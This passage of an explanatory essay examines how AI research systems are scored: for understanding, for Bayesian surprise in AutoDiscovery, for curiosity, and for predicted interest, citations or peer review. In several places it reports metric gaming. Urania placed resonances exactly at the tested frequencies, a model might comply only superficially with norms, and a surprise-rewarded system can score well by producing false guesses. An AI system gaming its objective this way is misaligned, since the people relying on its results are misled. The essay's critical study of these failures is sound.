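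Nothing in L measures understanding. The designers made the results easier to understand by choosing graphs and deleting lines, then left people to interpret them. This may be wise, since a program can't inflate a score for understanding that doesn't exist. The approach needs a fast search, because the program has to optimise again after every deletion. On a standard set of 81 states, an older program had found 51 in 150 hours of processor time, and Theseus found as many in under 15 minutes.

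The evidence that the solutions are easy to understand comes from the physicists who built Theseus, and outsiders might find them harder. Even the builders sometimes struggle to understand a design. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes the group's open-source successor to Theseus. Quanta Magazine reports that when PyTheus produced a new way to entangle particles that had never met, Krenn was sure the design was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and a team in China later built the experiment.

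### The detectors nobody could fully explain

Krenn has had less success in understanding designs for gravitational wave detectors. These instruments, the best known of which is LIGO in the United States, use lasers to measure tiny ripples in space-time. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) report that an algorithm called Urania found about 50 layouts that, in simulation, outperform a planned successor to LIGO's detectors. The best design for observing neutron stars just after they merge is about four times as sensitive on average, which could make almost 70 times as many events detectable.

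Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis, the team could confirm by calculation that the designs worked but did not understand why. The detector paper is more positive. The team simplified three of the designs by hand and identified their main principles. In one, light pushes on 10-gram mirrors in a way that amplifies the signal a thousandfold and the noise only slightly. Quanta Magazine describes another trick, a three-kilometre ring that circulates the light before it leaves the instrument. It took months to work out and seems to rest on ideas Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. But the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* says that many of the tricks are still completely alien to the researchers. The researchers seem to understand parts of a few designs but not the whole collection.

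Urania and Theseus both delete unnecessary parts, so simplification alone can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that each line in a Theseus graph has a plain meaning, while even a small Urania layout can have 187 adjustable settings that affect one another.

To make the neutron star design easier to understand, the team simplified it and gave up half its sensitivity. The number of detectable events grows with the cube of sensitivity, so the simpler detector would detect about an eighth as many. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by the group of Rana Adhikari, one of the paper's authors, says that simplified designs keep most of the improvement, but that is hard to reconcile with this case. An astronomer who mainly wants data could reasonably prefer the more sensitive design, even though nobody fully understands it.

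The best argument against that preference is that understanding helps people catch errors. Urania scores each detector design by simulating it at 100 frequencies. When it used fewer, it tended to place very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies being tested. Such a design scores well but is useless as a detector, and people who know what a resonance is can spot the problem. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) puts finding errors first among the benefits of theories people can interpret, ahead of suggesting analogies and connecting fields.

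### Scoring the norms of good science

Thais and colleagues want developers to build AI systems for science around five norms, with human understanding as the ultimate aim. Traceability means that a chain of reasoning links each claim to its evidence. Coherence means that findings fit established knowledge or openly flag a conflict with it. Verifiable claims are ones that others can check, calibrated claims come with accurate uncertainties, and intelligible ones let scientists ask what drives a result and how it would change if the inputs did. The paper leaves the scoring to future research, but the hospital could try something like this:

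| Norm | Possible score | How a poor report could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Share of claims that a checker can follow back to code or a source | It cites sound evidence for unimportant claims |
| Coherence | Number of unmentioned conflicts with established findings | It repeats the textbook |
| Verifiability | Share of claims that hold in a second group of patients | It reports that weight goes with waist size |
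| Calibration | Gap between stated probabilities and how often claims prove true | It gives every hypothesis the same average probability |
| Intelligibility | How well doctors predict new cases after reading it | It explains only the easy cases |

Calibration is the easiest of these goals to measure. If 5% of hypotheses are true, a system that gives each one a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which to believe. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), partly corrects for this. The uninformative system would score 0.0475, and a system that gave every true hypothesis a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0 would score 0. Verifiability is harder to measure because its meaning varies between fields. Chemists can repeat an experiment, but astronomers can't rerun a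 supernova and have to look for agreement between independent kinds of evidence.

Thais and colleagues suggest training models with a scientific constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own drafts. They also suggest rewarding each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. That might have caught Kosmos's mistake of ruling out an explanation with measurements from a single point in time. In mathematics a program can often check the steps, but in most of science experts would have to judge them, which is slow and expensive. Thais and colleagues also recognise that a model might learn to comply only superficially.

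The five norms are a good way to check whether a finding is sound, but they offer little help in choosing what to look for. A careful count of the grains of sand on a beach could satisfy all five by being easy to trace, consistent with what is known, repeatable, reported with an honest margin of error, and clear.

### Whose understanding counts

De Regt and Dieks didn't define understanding in terms of human minds, so a machine might in principle have it. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people, models, and people working with models in the same way. The tests would include combining information into an explanation and working out how things would differ if circumstances changed. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gives language models a task of the second kind. The model receives a question and a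 changed premise, such as "suppose every patient on drug A had drunk an extra litre of water a day". It must then write an explanation that sticks to the premise, names the intermediate steps and follows the consequences through. Marking the answers takes judgement because the model writes freely instead of picking from a list.

De Regt and Dieks's criterion for understanding includes the phrase "without exact calculation", which is hard to apply to a computer because everything a computer does is calculation. Krenn and Champion therefore replaced the criterion with a teaching test, in which a machine that understands something should be able to explain it to someone else. They admit that the test doesn't scale.

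Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that no current or near-future algorithm can have practical understanding. Stuart equates this kind of understanding with skills that someone has worked to acquire and deserves praise for, such as reading X-rays, as opposed to abilities like good eyesight. This may be a fair account of the word, but if a system reliably answered what-if questions about drug A, its answers would be just as useful to a hospital whether or not the system deserved praise. Stuart does allow that AI can increase people's own skills, as a tool or a collaborator.

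Thais and colleagues hold that science is a human institution that exists to produce human understanding, and that an AI system succeeds only by supporting that understanding. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the strongest objection: AI systems might invent mathematics that they can share with one another but can't explain to people, so waiting for people to understand would slow progress. It replies that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments could refute, and that people need explanations to supervise and direct the work. In March 2026 Thais and colleagues set aside the possibility of machines whose understanding could replace ours, because they saw no evidence that such machines were coming soon. That possibility is harder to set aside after the year's results in mathematics. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about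 590 days to read the 17 million lines of Lean in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers' checkers certified that every step of the proof is valid, but this doesn't mean that anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

Human and machine understanding don't usually compete. A system that can answer what-if questions will probably choose better experiments, and people benefit from the results. They compete when translating a machine's discoveries for people takes a lot of work, as it did for the simplified detector. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes the task as expressing those discoveries in a vocabulary that scientists can recognise and value. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain other systems' solutions, set exercises and track the student's progress. *The Industrialization of Research* warns about this dependence on AI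 to explain theories that AI produced, and a student may well be unable to tell a correct explanation from a plausible one. The exercises offer some protection. If doctors predict new cases better after a lesson on drug A, and the predictions are confirmed in real patients, the lesson probably contained something true.

### When prediction is enough

Schwartz, in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, observes that scientists distrust even testably correct predictions until someone explains them simply, and asks whether this distrust is necessary. It often isn't. A hospital can use any forecast with a good record to estimate how many dialysis machines it will need next month. Biologists use AlphaFold's structures even though, as the computer scientist Ellen Zhong points out, it gives a protein's folded shape "but not actually how you get there".

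Potochnik treats accurate prediction as an aim in its own right, which may require a different kind of model from the one that gives the most understanding. In a similar case from astronomy, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recall that two decades ago some colleagues dismissed work based on computer simulations as not real theory. Most astronomers now accept simulations, provided that researchers keep checking them against observations, and they may come to accept opaque AI models on the same condition.

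The comparison is limited because astronomers write the physics into a simulation themselves and can usually say what it assumes. Users of an opaque model have only its track record, which is a good guide while conditions stay the same. If the hospital changes its rules for prescribing drug A, last year's record will be of little use for predicting next month's demand for dialysis. The staff will need to know why the drug damages kidneys.

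## Rewarding surprise

When a forecast about drug A goes wrong, the hospital's staff learn where their understanding of the drug is incomplete. This suggests that research systems could also aim to find results that contradict expectations. Surprise has a practical advantage over understanding, because a program can calculate it. The program needs the beliefs held before a test, the beliefs held after it, and a way to measure the distance between them.

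### Improbable data and changed beliefs

The simplest measure of surprise is improbability. In information theory, a result with probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so rarer results score higher. Improbability is a poor guide to what is worth knowing, because almost anything is improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted the weights of the hospital's 5,000 patients to the gram, but the doctors would learn nothing from a list of them.

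Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure how far the data change an observer's beliefs instead. The observer starts with a prior, P(M), which spreads belief over possible models of the world. Data D turn the prior into a posterior, P(M|D), by Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which for a list of separate models is

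S = Σ P(M|D) log [P(M|D) / P(M)]

It is zero if beliefs stay the same, and it grows as the posterior favours models that the prior treated as unlikely.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that drug A harms kidneys. One patient has a blood reading seen in 1 in 1,000 patients whether or not the drug is harmful. The reading has about 10 bits of improbability but no Bayesian surprise, because it leaves the doctor's estimate at 10%. A second result has a probability of 0.6 if the drug is harmful and 0.1 if it isn't. This result is much less improbable, at 2.7 bits, but it raises the estimate to 40%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.45 bits. A system that looks for outliers would report the first result, even though only the second is evidence of harm.

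Itti and Baldi tested their measure on eight people watching television and video games. It was better than five rival measures, including one based on outliers, at predicting where they looked. About 72% of eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average, rising to 84% when all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. This is good evidence about attention, which is only a weak guide to significance. One use Itti and Baldi suggest is designing surprising advertisements.

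### Curiosity and compression

Researchers had been rewarding programs for similar quantities since 1990. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes the earliest version, in which a neural network predicted what a program would observe next and the program earned more reward when the network's errors were larger. Researchers assumed that the network had the most to learn where its errors were large.

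That assumption fails wherever there is noise. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a program rewarded for its prediction errors can watch a screen of static forever without getting better at predicting it. The hospital's table would cause the same problem if one column held a random digit for each patient. Such a program would guess the digit wrong nine times in ten and keep going back to that column.

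In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead of prediction errors. In the general form of this idea, called compression progress, a program stores everything it has observed, looks for shorter descriptions of it, and gets a reward for each bit it saves. Newton's law of gravity, for example, greatly shortens the description of a long record of falling apples. The reward comes from finding new regularities that the program is able to learn. It gets no reward for watching a dark room, which it can already predict, or a screen of static, which it can never compress.

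Compression progress is a much better scientific aim than improbability, but it depends heavily on the learner. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but a simple statistical learner would never discover this and would treat the digits as random noise. The reward also doesn't depend on what the regularity is about. A pattern in the hospital's filing codes might save far more bits than the discovery that drug A damages kidneys.

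Learning progress is also harder to estimate than prediction error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, discusses WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about its surroundings. WorldLLM worked best with the older reward for prediction error. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because of problems estimating that progress.

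A third version, from 1995, rewarded a program for the divergence between its beliefs before and after an observation. Itti and Baldi named this quantity Bayesian surprise ten years later.

### How AutoDiscovery scores a hypothesis

AutoDiscovery uses a language model as the observer whose beliefs change. Agarwal and colleagues chose to reward surprise rather than score interestingness directly because even scientists disagree a great deal about what is interesting. They also cite evidence that improbable research tends to have more impact.

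To test the hypothesis that drug A protects the kidneys of patients with diabetes, for example, AutoDiscovery first asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and the share of "true" answers serves as its degree of belief. The system then plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and checks the output. Finally, it shows the model the result and asks the same question the same number of times.

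AutoDiscovery turns the answers into Beta distributions, curves that show how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is as the probability that the hypothesis is true. It starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all values as equally plausible. Each "true" adds 1 to the first number, and each "false" adds 1 to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

If 8 of 10 sampled answers before the test are "true", the prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. If all 10 answers after the test are "false", AutoDiscovery adds them to the earlier ones and gets Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. The divergence between the two distributions is about 3.16 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

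Besides a large divergence, AutoDiscovery requires the mean to cross 0.5, so the model must switch between rating the hypothesis more likely true and more likely false. The search receives a reward of 1 for a surprise, however large the divergence, and 0 otherwise. The fall from 0.75 to 0.41 counts as a surprise. If the model had answered "true" only twice before the test and never after it, the mean would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.14 and the reward would have been 0.

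| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.71 | 0 |

The last two rows show how badly this rule can fail. A model that goes from mildly in favour to mildly opposed earns the full reward, while one that starts unanimous and then reverses almost all its answers earns nothing, although its beliefs moved furthest. When the model starts out in favour, the rule counts a surprise only if the "true" answers from both rounds total no more than the number of samples in one round. So the firmer the belief, the closer to unanimous the reversal has to be, even though most people would say that overturning a firm belief is the best kind of surprise.

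Agarwal and colleagues add the model's answers from before it sees evidence to those from after, so that its earlier belief still counts. GPT-4o first gave an average belief of 0.96 to the statement that health strongly predicts lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the average fell to 0.51, as if it had held no earlier belief. Adding the earlier answers gave 0.74, which seems more sensible for a well-founded belief followed by evenly balanced evidence.

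But asking one model more times, unlike examining more patients, adds no evidence about drug A. The main experiments used 30 samples in each round. With the same proportions as in the first row of the table, 30 samples give a divergence of 9.9 nats instead of 3.16.

In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues revised the method. The model now chooses from five answers, ranging from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. The reward is now based on the change in the mean instead of the divergence, and it grows with the size of that change. A correction makes runs with different numbers of samples comparable. The revision removes the worst anomalies in the table, but the published results come from the original version.

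### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery can't tell whether a hypothesis will be surprising until it has run the test, so it uses past results to guess where to look. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the results above it on the same branch. It then applies Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, which gives each branch a score:

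average reward + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(branch))

N is the number of tests so far, and C controls how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 50 tests. One branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 tests and scores 0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03. Another has produced 1 in 5 but scores 0.20 + 1.25 = 1.45, so the search tries it next. Five tests are too few to rule out a branch. As a branch gets more tests, the second term shrinks and the branch's rate of surprises matters more.

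After choosing a place in the tree, the system has the language model write a new hypothesis, tests it, and adds the reward to the record of every hypothesis above it. The system also limits how many hypotheses can branch directly from one point, and raises that limit as the search visits the point more often.

Across the 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than rival searches that used the same reward, and it did best on 17 of them. The rivals included generating each hypothesis independently, following a single chain, and always pursuing the most successful branch. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, always pursuing the most successful branch worked just as well as AutoDiscovery. All these comparisons count results that surprised the language model, so they show that the search is good at raising its own score, but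 people have to judge whether that score is worth raising.

### What people thought of the surprises

Agarwal and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and accepted only people with a master's or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject. They call these raters domain experts, but an engineering degree, for example, doesn't make someone an expert on freshwater fish. The raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

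The paper gives the number of hypotheses as "500+" in one place and 1,620 in another. Three people rated each hypothesis, so the most likely explanation is that there were 540 hypotheses and 1,620 ratings.

The raters used sliders to show whether they believed each hypothesis, found it interesting and thought knowing the answer would be useful. The researchers compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards, which came from asking the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

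| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About 67% of the surprises that AutoDiscovery found also surprised people, over three times the share for the next best reward. The result was similar for raters who knew the subject well (62%) and those who didn't (64%). So a language model's expectations seem to be a reasonable stand-in for those of educated people, at least on these datasets.

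The ratings for interest and usefulness, in the other two columns, matter more for choosing a research objective, and they hardly differ between rewards. Searches that produced six times as many human surprises didn't produce more interesting or more useful hypotheses. The reward whose hypotheses surprised people least got the highest ratings for both, although the differences are too small to mean much.

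Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too vague to guide a search. That may be so, but the same numbers are also consistent with surprise having little to do with either. A better defence of AutoDiscovery is that people were asked about the hypothesis and the value of knowing whether it was true, rather than about the result. Someone could find a question mildly interesting and its unexpected answer fascinating, and these ratings would not show the difference. Until people rate the finished findings, there is no good evidence that rewarding surprise produces results that people value more.

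Rewarding surprise may not lead a system to useful findings. A large trial that confirms what doctors already suspected about a drug could change how they treat thousands of patients and still earn no reward. The language model that measures surprise has no information about the hospital's own routines, so it might give a high score to a pattern in the admissions data that every nurse could explain. A chance result among hundreds of tests can also score highly.

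### Surprises that were already old news

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most current AI agents aren't curious at all. By their definition, a curious system predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions, chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned. In its most open-ended form, it also decides for itself what to investigate. They think AutoDiscovery comes closer than most but still relies on people to supply the datasets. It also stores its results in the search tree without updating the model.

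Suppose AutoDiscovery makes the surprising finding that drug A damages the kidneys of patients over 70. It might then test patients over 75, and then women over 70. A doctor who had read the first result would expect the other two, but all three can count as surprising because the language model gives its prior belief without seeing the first result.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, checked how often this happens in AutoDiscovery, which several of them had helped build. They showed experts in neuroscience and social science some of its hypotheses, each with the five most similar earlier ones and their results. In these small samples, the experts judged that earlier findings already bore on 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). The paper calls these hypotheses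 derivable from earlier discoveries, but it reports only that the experts found the earlier evidence informative, which is a weaker claim.

The proposed fix is to measure surprise against beliefs that take earlier findings into account, which the paper calls non-stationary surprisal. Before asking the model for its prior belief, the system shows it the 25 most similar hypotheses tested so far, along with their results. In runs of 200 tests, this cut the average number of surprises from 85.1 to 53.3, or about 37%.

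That is a net figure, since about 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Earlier findings had made these new results less expected, and they may deserve more attention than the rest. For example, if drug A harmed every older group except one, the exception could be a clue to the mechanism.

Changing the reward didn't improve the search by itself. The reward influenced which part of the tree the system explored, but the system still picked at random from the untried hypotheses it found there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it picks them, in three ways:

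- A filter drops a hypothesis if the earlier findings alone shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those findings probably give away the answer.
- A diversity rule then chooses the hypothesis that is least similar to the ones already tested.
- A check for duplicates removes restatements during the search, where the original version looked for them only at the end.

The three changes remove different kinds of repetition. The opposite of a tested hypothesis can pass the diversity rule if both hypotheses are unlike all the others, but the filter removes it because the answer is obvious. A restatement of an unsurprising hypothesis can pass the filter because the model's belief has barely changed. Only the duplicate check reliably removes it.

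Together the changes produced 30.6% more non-stationary surprises than the original search, or about 41 more in a run of 500 tests. They produced 13.4% more, or about 21, than the original search with the duplicate check added, so roughly half the improvement came from not testing the same thing twice. The count again relies on a language model's beliefs, and nobody asked people whether the extra surprises were worth having.

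The filter also has a drawback, noted in the paper. It would tend to reject a second study of drug A in different patients, because the result is predictable from the first study. The hospital would be wise to run the second study anyway before changing its prescriptions.

### Hurricanes with women's names

A belief can change for the first time, and on good evidence, without anyone learning much. *STATEFUL DISCOVERY* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) gives an example from a dataset about whether hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. AutoDiscovery's most surprising result came from testing whether property damage has a U-shaped relationship with the femininity of a storm's name. The test lowered the model's average belief in this hypothesis from 0.73 to 0.26.

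The drop earned a high score, but it only showed that a guess the system had made up was probably wrong. Two of the other three results that Chen and colleagues list were also rejected guesses. Agarwal and colleagues had also found that, across their original datasets, surprises overturned a belief more often than they created one. Any system that writes its own hypotheses and is rewarded when they fail can do well by steadily producing guesses that sound plausible but are false.

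Chen and colleagues' own system, StatefulDiscovery, examined the same data and reported that the link between names and deaths was due to when the storms happened. In the 1960s all the storms had female names, and a few of them were catastrophic. This finding changes how someone should read the whole dataset, because it gives a good reason to distrust the simple comparison. It doesn't prove that names have no effect, though the system's report came close to claiming that.

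StatefulDiscovery keeps a written record of each line of investigation. For every pattern it pursues, it lists a main hypothesis, rival explanations, ways the pattern could be an artefact of the data, and checks on whether the result is robust. It runs analyses to tell these apart and decides what it can claim. Surprise has a smaller role than in AutoDiscovery. When a result differs sharply from what the system expected, the system either starts a new investigation from it or treats it as a reason to continue the current one. This seems a better use of surprise, because an unexpected result is often a good place to look next even when it isn't worth reporting.

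Chen and colleagues compared the systems on 40 tasks. A language model judge scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it and for how much it added to a basic analysis. StatefulDiscovery produced 64 claims that scored at least 4 on both, or 24.5% of its total, while AutoDiscovery produced 36, or 9.3%. The judge preferred StatefulDiscovery's full set of claims on 32 of the 40 tasks. Two human annotators also scored a sample of the claims, and the judge's scores were usually within a point of their average.

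The comparison somewhat disadvantaged AutoDiscovery, because each system could run code only 40 times per task. AutoDiscovery's tree search was designed for 500 tests, so it had few results to guide it. StatefulDiscovery's claims were barely better supported than AutoDiscovery's, averaging 3.76 against 3.70, so its advantage came almost entirely from the greater value of its claims. An ordinary coding agent with no special method scored 4.22 for support, but its claims were less valuable than those of either system.

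When Chen and colleagues added StatefulDiscovery's components one at a time, the sets of rival hypotheses raised the average value of the claims from 2.63 to 3.23 but lowered their support from 3.52 to 3.18. Adding a step to assess the evidence before accepting a claim raised support to 3.63 but cut the number of claims from 277 to 142.

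## Learning what experts find interesting or will cite

StatefulDiscovery did well because its claims were more valuable, but a language model scored their value. Developers who prefer human judgement can collect scientists' opinions or past choices and build a program that predicts them. Such a program estimates interestingness, which is how much a result attracts the attention of informed judges. Researchers have tried this with ratings, citations, peer reviews and the theorems mathematicians single out.

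### Ratings from research leaders

SciMuse is a program that suggests research projects to individual scientists. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, built it around a map of 123,128 scientific concepts. A line joins two concepts if they appear together in the title or abstract of a paper, and it records the citations of every such paper. The map draws on more than 58 million papers.

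For each suggestion, SciMuse gives GPT-4 the titles of two researchers' recent papers and asks for a surprising joint project. In a third of cases, it also supplies two concepts that a separate model predicts will attract at least ten citations within three years. In another third it supplies a random pair of concepts, and in the rest it supplies none.

Gu and Krenn sent 48 suggestions each to 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, and collected 4,451 ratings from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, though about a quarter of the suggestions got a 4 or 5. PhD students did no better in a small comparison with six of the group leaders, where 148 student ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's averaged 2.50 and the newer GPT-5.2's averaged 2.58. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet,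 so this is weak evidence of what people can do at their best.

Gu and Krenn then tried two ways of predicting which suggestions would get a 4 or 5. They trained a small neural network on the ratings, giving it 25 measurements taken from the map and none of the text. They also had GPT-4o compare suggestions two at a time, using the titles of the rater's recent papers but not the ratings. They then ranked the suggestions from tens of thousands of these comparisons with the Elo system used in chess.

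The usual measure of such a ranking is the chance that it puts a randomly chosen liked suggestion above a randomly chosen one that wasn't liked. Guessing gives 50%, the network reached 63%, and GPT-4o reached 67%. The network did a little better at the top, where 49% of the suggestions it ranked in the first five had earned a 4 or 5, about twice the rate for suggestions picked at random.

It is less clear what the network learned. Group leaders tended to prefer projects close to their own field, and the map contains that information. The network may also have learned which group leaders give high marks, because Gu and Krenn divided the suggestions at random between training and testing, so one person's ratings could appear in both sets. The raters were also an unusual group, since all worked for one organisation, 104 of the 110 came from natural science institutes, and most of the people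 invited didn't take part.

Even an accurate prediction of what experts find interesting would not be enough to decide what to study. Gu and Krenn treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought, which is a weaker claim than saying it is worth pursuing. A kidney specialist could find a project on drug A fascinating and still decide against it because the data would take ten years to collect.

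Experts also seem less interested in suggestions with higher expected citations. Suggestions built on concepts with high predicted citations had an average interest rating of 2.35, against 2.45 for those built on random concepts. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, but the map shows the same pattern, with heavily cited concepts raising a suggestion's predicted citations and lowering its ratings.

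### Citations as a verdict

Citations are much easier to collect than ratings. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, also give a philosophical reason for using them. David Hume argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste, and Tong and colleagues think citations record such a verdict. The analogy is loose, because anyone who writes a paper can cite, and people cite work to criticise it as well as to build on it.

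Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million on the preprint site arXiv. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. The team then trained language models, called Scientific Judge, to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them, and pick the more cited paper.

During training, the model answers the same question several times. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, and the training method compares each score with the average for that question. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so the method mildly reinforces each right answer and discourages each wrong one three times as strongly. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that question.

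To test the judge, Tong and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted a success only if it picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a model that always picked the first paper would never succeed. The best version of Scientific Judge scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6%.

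The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck. Scientific Judge was ahead in mathematics and physics, and GPT-5.4 in computer science and the remaining fields. A large general model can already predict citations this well, which may be the more interesting result. A much smaller model needed hundreds of thousands of examples to match it.

Tong and colleagues ran a good set of controls:

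| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work on later papers? | 904 pairs from 2025, after the training period | 83.1% |
| Does it work in new fields? | Training on computer science only, testing on all fields | 76.4%, up from 69.7% |
| Does it predict reviewers' scores? | 611 pairs from ICLR, a machine learning conference | 88.5% |
| Does it predict online attention? | 599 pairs with scores from Altmetric | 86.3% |
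| Does it only detect famous authors? | 541 pairs matched by author and institution | Training still helped |
| Does it only detect popular topics? | 245 pairs on closely similar topics | Training still helped |

In the last two tests, training added between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points, so the judge is unlikely to be just recognising a famous laboratory or a popular subject. The tests with reviews and online attention are harder to interpret. They show that the judge learned something broader than citation counts, but fashionable papers tend to do well with reviewers, on social media and in citations, whatever their scientific value.

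The judge would probably be less accurate in actual use. One paper in every training pair had clearly won, but a research system choosing among its ten best candidates has to compare ones that are closely matched. The judge was also trained on the abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the results, whereas the hospital system has only a hypothesis before it tests drug A.

### Ideas written to please the judge

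Tong and colleagues next used the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, each is compared with seven others, so an idea that wins five comparisons gets a reward of 0.71.

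After training on 4,000 papers, the larger generator beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time. It won 61.0% of contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

No person rated these ideas in the main comparison, and nobody carried them out. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided every contest by majority vote, including those in which they competed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential. The evidence shows that training on one model's preferences produces ideas that other models prefer.

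Citations may also account for less of the improvement than the headline figure suggests. When Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with the same model before its citation training, the generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. So most of the gain came from optimising for a language model's judgments, and training that model on citations added 8.5 points.

AI judges can easily miss whether an idea would work. Gu and Krenn mention a study in which 79 reviewers found AI ideas for language processing research more novel than human ones, and a separate study with 43 participants that found the AI ideas harder to carry out. Developers would learn more from a similar test of Scientific Thinker with people than from another contest between models.

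### An automated peer reviewer

Peer reviewers say directly whether they think research deserves publication. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, runs machine learning experiments, writes papers about them and reviews its own work. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. A longer version of the same paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), explains how the reviewer works.

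The reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, with no extra training. It reads the manuscript and the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and writes five independent reviews. It then acts as the area chair, who weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the manuscript.

Lu and colleagues compared an automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training. Human reviewers scored 66%.

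This is a low standard. The human figure comes from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the 206 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 99. The two figures being compared also come from different papers at different conferences.

The automated reviewer and human reviewers score equally but make opposite mistakes. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%. It rejected 17% of the papers ICLR had accepted, while human reviewers rejected 52%. If a conference received 1,000 papers and accepted 320, the automated reviewer would, at these rates, accept 266 of the 320 and 354 of the other 680. Most of the papers it accepted would therefore be ones the conference had rejected.

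One sentence in the instructions can change this balance. In a separate test, Yamada and colleagues told the model to accept papers when unsure, and the share of rejected papers it let through rose from 45% to 88%. When they told it to reject papers when unsure, the share fell to 18%. So a developer who uses such a reviewer as a research objective is choosing how strict it should be, even if unintentionally.

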